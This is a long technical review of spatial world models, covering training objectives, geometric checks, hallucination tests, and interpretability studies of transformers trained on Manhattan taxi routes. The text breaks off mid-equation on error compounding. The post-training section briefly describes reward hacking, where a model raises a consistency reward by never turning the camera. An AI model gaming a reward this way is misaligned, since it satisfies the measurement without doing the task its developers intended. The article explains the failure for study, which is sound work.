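# Aligning spatial world models with true geometry and human preferences, and the effect on hallucination

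## What a spatial world model predicts, and what its predictions are checked against

A spatial world model is a learned system that predicts how a scene will look or change as a camera, robot or software agent acts in it. Robot engineers use these models to try out a movement before a machine makes it, to produce training data for control software, and to test that software without hardware. Other models generate worlds for people to explore. For example, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that simulates an interactive world in real time, with sound.

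Usage of the term is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, to learned simulators, and to systems that output future observations and actions together. In the narrower sense that matters here, a world model is a learned probability distribution over the next observation, given the past observations and actions and the action now chosen:

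$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, usually a camera image; $a_t$ is the action, such as a motor command or a turn of the camera; $h_t$ is the history so far; and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The state of the environment includes things the observation doesn't show, such as a chair behind the camera. The ideal prediction, as Zhu writes it, therefore averages over every state consistent with the history.

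To predict more than one step ahead, the model uses each prediction as part of the input for the next. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

### The parts, and three kinds of model

An encoder compresses each observation into a latent, a short internal code. A dynamics model takes the latent and the action and outputs the next latent. A decoder turns the predicted latent into pixels. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) trains an encoder that reduces a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, to 4,096 numbers. The dynamics model does not receive any information that the encoder drops.

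Video world models have all three parts and output images. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a current example, accepts text, images, video, sound and actions. It represents camera movement as the change in the camera's position and orientation from one moment to the next.

Latent predictors do not need the decoder. The model in *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) encodes an observation as a feature vector and predicts the vector that will follow a given action, so that a planner can judge how much progress the action makes towards a goal image. Language world models predict outcomes as text. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what a web page, phone or operating system will return after an agent clicks or types.

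### Pretraining

Developers first train a world model on a large set of recordings. One method is next-token prediction, which is also used to train language models. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both text and video. A tokenizer converts the current state and the action into a sequence of discrete symbols, treated as the question, and converts the next state into a second sequence, treated as the answer. Training raises the probability of each correct answer symbol given the question and the answer symbols before it.

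The other common method, flow matching, works on continuous latents. Take the latent $x$ of a recorded clip, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two: $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$, where the noise level $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and has to estimate the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. The loss, which Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, use as the basis for training a robot world model, is

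$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,c,\tau}\,\big\lVert u(x_\tau, \tau, c;\theta) - (\epsilon - x) \big\rVert^2$$

The network is $u$, with parameters $\theta$, and $c$ stands for the conditions, such as earlier frames, text or actions. The difference $\epsilon - x$ is the true direction, or velocity, and the double bars measure how far the estimate is from it. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over clips, noise draws, conditions and noise levels. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and moves against the estimated velocity in small steps until a clean latent remains. *Cosmos 3* combines the two methods, producing language token by token and everything else by removing noise.

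Both objectives train the model to match recorded footage, and to that extent the truth. But they average over everything in the frame, so a chair in the wrong place may be penalised less than a slight change of lighting across a wall. Wu and colleagues note that squared-error training tends to blur video, and that other researchers have linked likelihood training to repetition and hallucination in language models. The recordings are also limited. Robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues report that existing video world models often fail to respond to actions unlike those in the data. The ability to show the effect of the commanded action is called action following.

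### Pose, depth and matching points

Checking a predicted scene takes a little geometry. A camera's pose is its position and orientation. The depth of a pixel is the distance, along the camera's line of sight, to the surface that the pixel shows. If pose and depth are known, each pixel fixes a point in space, and a second camera must show that point at one particular place in its own image. For a pixel $p$ with depth $d$, the place is

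$$p' \sim K\,(R\,d\,K^{-1}p + b)$$

where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ and $b$ are the rotation and shift between the two cameras, and $\sim$ means equal up to scale. The pixels $p$ and $p'$ are matching points: the same spot on a chair leg, in two pictures. Without the depth, the two poses still confine $p'$ to a line in the second image, the epipolar line.

The benchmark *RoboWorM* (2026) applies the full rule. It projects the pixels of a generated video into 3D space and then into the neighbouring cameras, and measures how much colour and depth differ where the views overlap. *MBench* (2026) adds the epipolar rule for frames with similar poses but separated in time. Generated frames have no recorded camera poses, so *MBench* estimates them with a 3D foundation model, a pretrained network that recovers depth, pose and scene structure from images. The check therefore compares the video with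 itself, using estimates that contain their own errors.

### Four standards for one room

Suppose a robot's camera faces a table with a red chair to its left. The camera turns right until both are out of view and a bare side wall fills the frame, then turns back. A world model receives the first image and the turning commands, and generates the video. One might want four things from it.

| Standard | Question about the room | What a check needs |
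|---|---|---|
| Faithful representation | Does the latent still carry the chair's position while the camera faces the wall? | The true state, for example from a simulator |
| Geometric accuracy | Does each predicted view show the layout that the real camera would show after the same commands? | Footage or simulator data for the same turn |
| Geometric consistency | Do the views all fit some single 3D room? | The generated frames alone |
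| Human approval | Do people find the video convincing? | Judges, or a network trained to imitate them |

The first standard has an exact definition. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding the room after the real turn must give the same latent as applying the learned dynamics to the earlier latent. Second, two different states must never share a latent. Without the second condition, an encoder that gave every image the same latent would pass, because a constant is easy to predict.

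If nothing in the room moves, a video that is accurate in every frame is also consistent, because the real views all come from one room. An inconsistency therefore proves that some frame is false, even if nobody has measured the room. But a consistent video can still be inaccurate. For example, the side wall may be bare in the real room, but the model may generate a doorway there and keep it in the same spot in every frame that shows the wall. A viewer would have no complaint because the views agree.

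Views also agree when the camera hardly turns. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a task close to the room example, using 360 reference clips in which an object leaves the camera's view and later returns, changing all the while. LTX-Video, a generator with no camera input, had the best scores for smooth motion, object consistency and 3D consistency, but it kept the camera almost still and scored 17 out of 100 for following the camera path. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) warns of the same effect when a model returns to an earlier viewpoint, because slow camera movement can inflate the similarity of the two frames. Matching views can also be wrong when objects change, as they do in *MemoBench*. If ice is melting in a glass on the table, a perfect copy of the first view is the wrong prediction for when the camera returns.

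Generated video can be geometrically consistent without being accurate, and the clearest numbers on this come from robot manipulation. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 3D reconstruction to generated videos and to reference videos of robot tasks from a simulator, so that reconstruction errors would not count against the generator. The video generator CogVideoX scored 3.09 out of 4 on geometric consistency, compared with 2.91 for the reference videos, and it also scored slightly higher on aesthetic quality. But on locating the objects that the robot was handling, it scored 0.16 out of 2, compared with 1.35 for the reference videos. Because CogVideoX beat the reference videos on consistency and aesthetics, neither score can be a measure of closeness to the reference, although the consistency score includes one comparison with the simulator's true depth. The aesthetic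 score comes from networks that predict human taste, not from people. CogVideoX also scored well below the reference videos on general image quality, so object location was not its only weakness.

Human approval depends heavily on the question judges are asked. Checking a known task for mistakes measures something different from choosing the nicer clip. Wang and colleagues asked 70 annotators whether each video showed a coherent, plausible interaction that carried out the task correctly, and the ratings closely followed a score built from metrics that track task success.

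### Hallucination, ordinary error and uncertainty

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible output that is false of the environment it is supposed to describe. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires a specified reference world, which determines whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In a video the claims are implicit, for instance that the side wall has a doorway. Hansen and Wang include fluency in their definition and classify hallucinations as perceptual, action-marginalized or scene-diverging, according to which stage fails.

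Many wrong predictions, such as a smeared chair or a flickering wall, are ordinary errors rather than hallucinations, and anyone watching can see them. Training a model only for looks could therefore make matters worse by replacing a visible error with a hallucination, for example if the smeared chair becomes a crisp chair in the wrong place.

Another kind of uncertainty concerns what is out of sight. The first image in the room example does not settle whether the side wall has a doorway, so a good model should give some probability to each possibility. A single rollout can't show these probabilities, because it shows either a doorway or a blank wall, equally sharp in either case. Estimating them requires generating many rollouts and counting how many show a doorway. If three in ten do, and about three in ten such walls have one, the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities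 match the actual frequencies. If all ten show a doorway and the wall is bare, the model is confidently wrong. If the camera had already shown the bare wall a moment earlier, uncertainty could not explain a generated doorway. As Liu and colleagues point out, calibration is not a complete solution. An agent can avoid a false statement by reporting that it doesn't know where the door is, but it still has to find the door to leave the room.

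### Acting on a false prediction

A planner is a program that chooses actions. In the web agents that Wu and colleagues built, one model proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, another model scores the outcomes against the goal, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. If the robot's goal is to leave the room, the path to the non-existent doorway may score highest because the prediction includes that doorway. Choosing the highest-scoring prediction favours errors that make an action look better than it is, and the planner has no sign that a fluent prediction is wrong.

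*RoboPhys-3D* includes a test of how well models predict what happens next. Wang and colleagues converted the generated videos into robot commands and replayed them in the simulator. They combined the result with the success of a control policy trained on the videos and an assessment by a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. CogVideoX's combined score was 16.5 per cent of that of the simulator's reference videos. It also had the best collision score of any model, but a robot can avoid collisions by not completing the task.

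### Post-training and reward

Post-training is further training of a pretrained model towards a narrower goal. Sometimes this only means training on more recordings, as when Gao and colleagues adapt *DreamDojo* to a particular robot. More often it uses a reward, a number that scores each output. Wu and colleagues have the model generate several predictions for the same situation, compare each with the recorded next state, and make the closer ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

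Each of the four standards can supply an alignment objective, meaning a loss or reward that ties the model to the true environment, to geometric rules or to human preferences. A reward for accuracy requires a record of what happened after the same actions, which is expensive to collect. Developers can apply a reward for consistency to any scene because it needs only the generated frames, but a model would also earn that reward by never turning the camera. This is reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

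## Whether a model's internal map matches its environment

A reward on a model's output gives no direct information about the latent behind it, so it doesn't settle whether the model meets the first of the four standards for the room, faithful representation. To check this, researchers need an environment they know completely, such as a street map.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route is written as a line of text with the origin, the destination, a series of compass moves such as N or SW, and an end marker. The model never receives the map. It learns only to predict the next symbol, which makes it far simpler than a video model. But the right prediction depends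 on the taxi's current location, which the text doesn't give after the origin.

The researchers made one training set by joining the pickup and drop-off points of real rides with the shortest path, another by adding random traffic delays to the map before finding the path, and a third by generating random walks from intersection to intersection. The models trained on each set did well on the usual checks. The move a model rated most likely was legal about 99 per cent of the time or more, and 96 to 99 per cent of complete routes between new pairs of places were valid.

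However, legal moves are weak evidence that a model has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. More generally, the Myhill-Nerode theorem on formal languages implies that for any two distinct states, there is some sequence of moves that one allows and the other forbids. The shortest such sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

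### The stress, detour and compression tests

In the stress test, the researchers pick a random origin and destination, let the model generate a route by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and trace the route on the true map. A move is illegal if no street leaves the current intersection in that direction.

Vafa and colleagues used 6,400 of these routes to reconstruct the map that the outputs imply. Their algorithm keeps the intersections in their true places and follows each route, drawing a true street wherever the route uses one. When a move matches no street, the algorithm draws a new one to the nearby intersection that lets the rest of the route continue longest. The map reconstructed for the random-walk model could not be a real city, because some streets labelled north-west headed east and others would have needed flyovers.

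The researchers also tested whether random errors could explain this. They corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and ran the algorithm again. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so random errors are not the explanation. But the test doesn't rule out that the model has a correct map and mistakes its place on it, since those errors would not be random.

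At each step of a route, the detour test has a set probability of replacing the model's move with the legal move the model gave the lowest probability, provided the taxi can still reach the destination within the limit of about 100 moves. The random-walk model completed 51 per cent of its routes when the test replaced three moves in four, whereas the shortest-path model completed only 6 per cent when it replaced one in ten.

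The compression test starts from two different routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Whatever can legally follow one can legally follow the other. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route, $s_1$, and check each continuation $x$ after the second route, $s_2$:

$$p_\theta(x_j \mid s_2, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}) > \epsilon \quad \text{for every symbol } x_j$$

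The threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and a pair fails if any of the 30 continuations contains a violation. The random-walk model passed on half the states, the shortest-path model on 10 per cent and the model trained with traffic delays on 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised the random-walk model's pass rate to 99 per cent, but the model then accepted so many continuations that it could seldom distinguish states that differ.

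Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the street map.

### Reading and editing the taxi's position

All three tests examine outputs, and an output test cannot separate a wrong map from a right map badly used. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore looked inside the random-walk model. At each symbol, each of its 48 layers passes on a vector of 1,600 numbers. The researchers averaged this vector over many visits to an intersection $v$, giving $c_v$, and subtracted the overall average $\bar c$:

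$$u_v = c_v - \bar c$$

The result $u_v$ is a feature, meaning a direction in the space of latents that represents one intersection. To read the taxi's position, the researchers found the average $c_v$ closest to the current vector. On rides not used for fitting, this method was at least 90 per cent accurate for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

A readout of this kind is a probe. It shows that the latent contains the position, but the model might not use it. Beckmann and colleagues tested use with what they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move east of its destination, so that the right move is W. Another intersection, T, is one move south of the destination, where the right move is N. The researchers subtract the feature for X from the latent and add the feature for T:

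$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the model uses the position, its next move should now be N, although the text of the route still leads to X. The edit worked in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. The model never made the move from T without an edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of scenes when the edit used randomly chosen intersection features. For 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

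The street-steering test checks whether the model's map also includes streets. The researchers add the feature of one intersection to an otherwise averaged latent, feed in a legal move, and record which intersection's feature grows most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was in the top five for 93.3 per cent. A separate set of probes, fitted to ordinary rides, predicted the correct next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases at intersections left out of the fitting.

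To steer the taxi to its destination, the model uses a second mechanism, separate from its knowledge of legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. It is a plane in the space of latents where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to the goal, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi headed the chosen way. When they removed the plane, more than 99 per cent of moves stayed legal, but arrivals at distant goals fell from 94 to 23 per cent, so an agent can have a good map and still navigate poorly.

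### How a faithful map leads to illegal moves

The same model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of stress rides. A rerun of the detour test used 10,000 pairs of places, again with three moves in four subject to replacement. The model made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of these rides, stopped in the wrong place on 10.7 per cent and reached the goal on 63.6 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal moves to the way the model stores its map.

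The model has 4,516 intersection features but only 1,600 numbers per layer, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. This overlap is called superposition. The features are more crowded than they need to be, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. The angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, so when one intersection's feature is active, its neighbours are partly active too.

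Intersections that allow the same legal moves tend to have similar features, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves, and 91 per cent of the features lay closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal from its true position. The model also infers its position from the last several moves, so it can often recover from such a mistake.

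A slip depends on the balance between signal and noise. The researchers call the strength of the true intersection's feature the write, $w$, and treat the rest of the position signal, $n$, as noise. For a wrong intersection whose feature lies at angle $\varphi$ to the true one, the activation is $w\cos\varphi + n\cdot u$, where $u$ is the wrong feature scaled to length one. It overtakes the true intersection when

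$$n\cdot u > w\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

A weak write therefore makes confusion easier in two ways. Less noise is enough for the model to confuse the true intersection with a close neighbour, and the model can also confuse it with distant features, which share few legal moves with it. For a feature with $\cos\varphi = 0.65$, the typical figure for a harmless slip, the noise along that feature must exceed 178 when the write is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in their repairs. The noise need only exceed 85 when the write is 244, the median when a wrong but similar feature led to an illegal move.

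The write is weakest in situations that almost never occurred in training. Training routes started a median of 9 moves from their destination, while stress rides started a median of 32 moves away. In some states, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of training-like states and 5.4 per cent of stress states, but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal endings. Repeated forced detours also led to such states by keeping the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, although a single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a free one.

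Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the signal just before the error:

- In 25 per cent, a wrong intersection with a fairly similar feature was the most active.
- In 24 per cent, the true intersection was still the most active, but weaker wrong features added enough to the output to make an illegal move likely.
- In 29 per cent, the signal was so corrupted that the leading feature had almost nothing in common with the true one.
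- In 16 per cent, a separate feature that promotes stopping was active late in a long ride, and the position signal was noisy.

Most of the remainder were unlucky draws of moves that the model had rated extremely improbable.

The evidence for this account is causal as well as descriptive. Weakening the write and adding noise in healthy states produced illegal moves. Where the true intersection still led, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 90 per cent. Adding the correct intersection's feature after every move raised legal stress rides from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, completed detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Better localisation helps, but the last two gains are modest, and the model still fails more than a quarter of detours even when it receives its true position at every step.

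A model can fail the compression test even when its latent gives the correct location. In 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the latent gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures occurred in the continuations. With the routes fixed and only the destination changed, the score fell from 0.98 for goals up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for goals more than 60 moves away. A high score can also be misleading, because a model can give both routes the same wrong continuations. Early in the training of a smaller model, the score was already 0.40 when fewer than 2 per cent of its stress rides stayed on the map.

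The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered a map when, after any route to a given state, it allows exactly the continuations that the true map allows. This definition considers only outputs, so the random-walk model fails it whatever it stores internally, and its bad routes would matter to a passenger. Beckmann and colleagues show that this model's bad routes did not mean its internal map was bad.

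### Models trained on other routes

The finding does not carry over to the other taxi models. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five networks:

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Teleportation works | Next intersection read | Stress rides without illegal move | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
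| Shortest paths with traffic delays | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, also trained to predict its next latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The type of route a model is trained on matters more than the amount of data. The model trained with traffic delays has the same design as the large random-walk model and processed more symbols in training (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), yet most of its intersections cannot be read reliably. Both it and the shortest-path model do have a working goal compass. A sense of direction and some knowledge of common routes may be enough for ordinary trips. In the 2024 tests, 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes between new pairs of places were the true shortest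 path.

The small models had a lower rate of localisation errors than the large one, but they trained for six passes over the same data while the large model trained for one, which makes it harder to compare sizes.

Vafa and colleagues found the same effect of varied data in the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on the compression test, and one trained on championship games scored 0. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that this is because random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover more of the possible moves.

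In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on 4-by-4 grids by erasing a model's internal record of past directions in a single layer at a time. In a model trained on random walks, performance on longer loops was near zero when they erased the record in early layers and perfect when they erased it from layer 8 onwards, so by then the model had computed its position and no longer needed the record. Models trained to output shortest paths needed the record at every layer. One of them solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but only 3.6 per cent of problems that required crossing a 5-by-5 grid. Further training on random walks improved this model's generalisation, but it still needed the record at every layer. The models differed in their task as well as their data, so the experiment isolates the effect of the data less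 cleanly than the taxi comparison does. The random-walk model's last layers also grouped squares by the moves they allow, which resembles affordance packing.

Part of the problem is that next-symbol training never requires a compact record of position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up any earlier symbol whenever it needs one. It has no reason to compress the past into a belief state, a summary $b_t$ that predicts the future as well as the full history does:

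$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

To fix this, they add a second network during training that predicts the model's next latent from the current latent and the next symbol. They prove that if both this prediction and the next-symbol prediction are exact, the latent is a belief state. The last row of the table shows the effect. The gain is largest for streets, which determine where a move leads.

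### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

A model can also predict well from a representation that doesn't support other questions about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by retraining instead of reading latents. They take a pretrained model, fine-tune it on a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the true state, and look at how it extends the pattern to new inputs. They repeat this for many such datasets. If the model relies on the true state $\phi(x)$, two inputs in the same state should receive the same answer, and inputs in different states should often receive different ones. Two scores measure this:

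$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m$ is the fine-tuned model. Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. The method is called an inductive-bias probe because it measures which patterns the model tends to learn from little data.

For the main experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In the true law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five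 samples of solar systems. None was the true law, and some did not include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law all five times, so the task was feasible.

In Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. When the researchers trained models to output the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues infer that the models group states by which moves are legal next. The taxi model's features are grouped in the same way, but nearly all can still be read separately, which qualifies that inference. The Othello transformer had also learned something about the board, since after fine-tuning to judge which colour had more tiles, it was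 right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the same network without pretraining.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit result to the input format. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. The best linear readout of the coordinates from these codes reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the raw coordinates, with some noise to make the model tolerant of its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the parameters of an ellipse almost exactly but the force only roughly, and with two positions the reverse was true.

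The ellipse model also predicted further ahead with less error. An ellipse accurately describes these orbits, so the representation can be true without a force law, although it is unsuitable for questions about force. The evidence comes only from probes, and Liu and colleagues did not edit the force or the ellipse to see whether the predictions would change to match.

### What a probe shows, and what an intervention adds

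A probe shows that a simple rule can extract a fact from a latent, but the rule may succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear readout of latitude and longitude to the random-walk taxi model and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.988, but the same readout on an untrained network still reached about 0.5. In the 2024 tests, a probe found the current intersection in the shortest-path model 91 per cent of the time, although later edits to its position usually had no effect. The directions that are best for reading a fact are also not always the ones the model uses. In another experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the position more accurately than the averaged features did, at 92 against 54 per cent, but was worse for teleportation, at 21 against 36 per cent.

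If changing a latent in an intervention changes the output, that adds evidence that the model uses the latent. Any large edit may disturb a network, so interventions need controls, which is why the random-feature result in the teleportation test matters. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. As Beckmann and colleagues trained a small random-walk model, success at street steering fell from 59 to 32 per cent while the street probes improved from 72 to 83 per cent. They suspect that the artificial set-up, with a single past position, had become too unlike what the model normally uses. Probing and intervention, like the inductive-bias probe, require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

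False outputs therefore do not prove that a model's internal map is false, since the random-walk taxi model makes illegal turns with a nearly complete map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how training can also produce correct outputs from a partly false map. Its toy world has two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict one step ahead learns that A leads to C. A model also trained to predict two steps ahead strengthens a link from A to D as well, because D leads to E, even though the data never contains a move from A to D. Its prediction of E is correct but relies partly on this false link. Zhong and colleagues call this a structural hallucination, which stretches the term because the final output need not be false.

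### Three senses of drift

A representation can drift from its environment in three senses. Let $s_t$ be the true state, $z_t$ the latent, and $g$ a readout fitted on familiar histories and, ideally, confirmed by intervention.

| Sense of drift | Familiar histories | Unfamiliar histories | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | $g(z_t)$ is often wrong | $g(z_t)$ is often wrong | Position in the shortest-path model |
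| Fails outside the training distribution | $g(z_t) = s_t$ | $g(z_t)$ is often wrong | Position in the random-walk model, late in a ride and far from the goal |
| Right but misused | $g(z_t) = s_t$, but the output is false of $s_t$ | The same | Illegal moves while the true intersection is still the most active |

"Drift" is a loose term for a representation that was wrong from the start, because it never moved away from an accurate one. This case is also the hardest to prove, since a better readout might find an accurate representation where others failed. The example of misuse is not purely misuse, because noise from other intersections had already contaminated the signal.

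Whether a model's internal map matches its environment also depends on which representation "map" refers to. In the random-walk model, the stored map of intersections and streets stays correct while the estimate of the taxi's current position fails. A test that does not separate the two will count position errors as map errors.

Each fault needs a different correction. If the representation was never right, the model needs different training data or a different objective, as the change from shortest paths to random walks shows. If the representation fails on unfamiliar histories, the model needs training on those histories, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest for long rides to distant goals but did not try. If the model misuses a correct representation, a loss that only makes the latent easier to read may achieve little, because the latent already contains the state.

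The taxi world has a finite list of places, and each move has one certain result. Neither is true of a room, so researchers who probe video generators' features for depth or camera pose have no complete list of states to check against. They should also expect more frequent failures on unfamiliar histories, because each error in a rollout can move the next input further from the training data.

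## How false predictions arise and spread during a rollout

The taxi models read and wrote symbols, so they never had to interpret a picture. In a video world model, false content can enter when the encoder compresses a frame, when the dynamics model makes its next prediction, or over many steps of a rollout. Hansen and Wang separate these cases in a world model they trained.

Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and Atari games. Each task has recorded actions and a working simulator, so the researchers can check a prediction by running the same actions in the simulator. The model has 350 million parameters, with 250 million in the dynamics model and the rest in the encoder and decoder. They trained the encoder and decoder first, froze them, then trained the dynamics model on the resulting latents.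 They used 200 tasks for pretraining and held back the other ten.

### What fails at each stage

In a perceptual hallucination, the picture is false before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the false maze.

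To test for this, the researchers encode and decode a real frame, then compare the result with the original using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase means a tenth of the squared pixel error. Reconstructions scored 38.3 dB on ten tasks from pretraining and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks, so the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the unseen ones. The encoder and decoder of the video generator Wan 2.1, trained on far more data, scored about 36.5 dB on both sets with a latent of the same size, so compression to that size did not cause the drop.

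In an action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The video looks plausible, but it shows what usually happens next in such a scene, whatever the command. The test shuffles the actions within a batch of clips, so that clips receive commands that belong to others, and compares the one-step training loss with and without the shuffle:

$$r = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\text{shuffled actions})}{\mathcal{L}(\text{true actions})}$$

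Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored when $r$ is below 1.1, that is, when wrong commands raise the loss by less than 10 per cent.

Training can produce this failure because recordings tie actions to situations. Suppose that in every recording of the room with the red chair, the camera turned right at the table. A model can then predict the turn from the table alone. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give the general case. With a finite set of actions, the chance that state $s'$ follows state $s$ in the recordings is

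$$P_{\text{rec}}(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true dynamics and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often whoever made the recordings chose action $a$ in state $s$. If they nearly always chose the same action in a given state, a model can fit the recordings by learning $P_{\text{rec}}$, which does not depend on the action. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove the extreme case, where the data contain only one action per situation, for a simplified predictor of success and failure. Any such predictor that uses the action has a counterpart that ignores it and fits the data equally well.

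Nam and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained on expert demonstrations. They kept the state fixed, swapped the action and measured how much the prediction changed. In four environments, predictions changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. For example, an agent that has to push a block almost always heads for the block when it is far away, and the model's predictions in those states changed little when the action was different.

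A low ratio in the shuffle test can also mean that the action made no visible difference. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, ran two different commands from the same exact state of a soft-object simulator. The commands moved the simulated particles differently, but 41.5 per cent of the resulting image pairs were identical one step later. In those cases, the images cannot show that a model was wrong to treat the two commands alike.

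Scene-diverging hallucination appears over several steps. In Pong, for instance, the model may teleport the ball back into play when a player scores. The test compares the rollout with a crude baseline that repeats the last real frame:

$$\Delta\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(\text{rollout}) - \text{PSNR}(\text{repeated frame})$$

Hansen and Wang call a rollout divergent if this gain is zero or negative. This test only roughly approximates the definition. A blurred rollout can score worse than a frozen picture without containing any impossible event, and a teleporting ball may barely affect the score because it covers so few pixels. None of the three tests checks whether the output is fluent, so they also detect ordinary errors.

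### How small errors compound

Rollouts diverge partly because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose that a model starting from a correct state makes an error of at most $\epsilon$ in one step, and that a step multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. The error $e$ then obeys

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \ldots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

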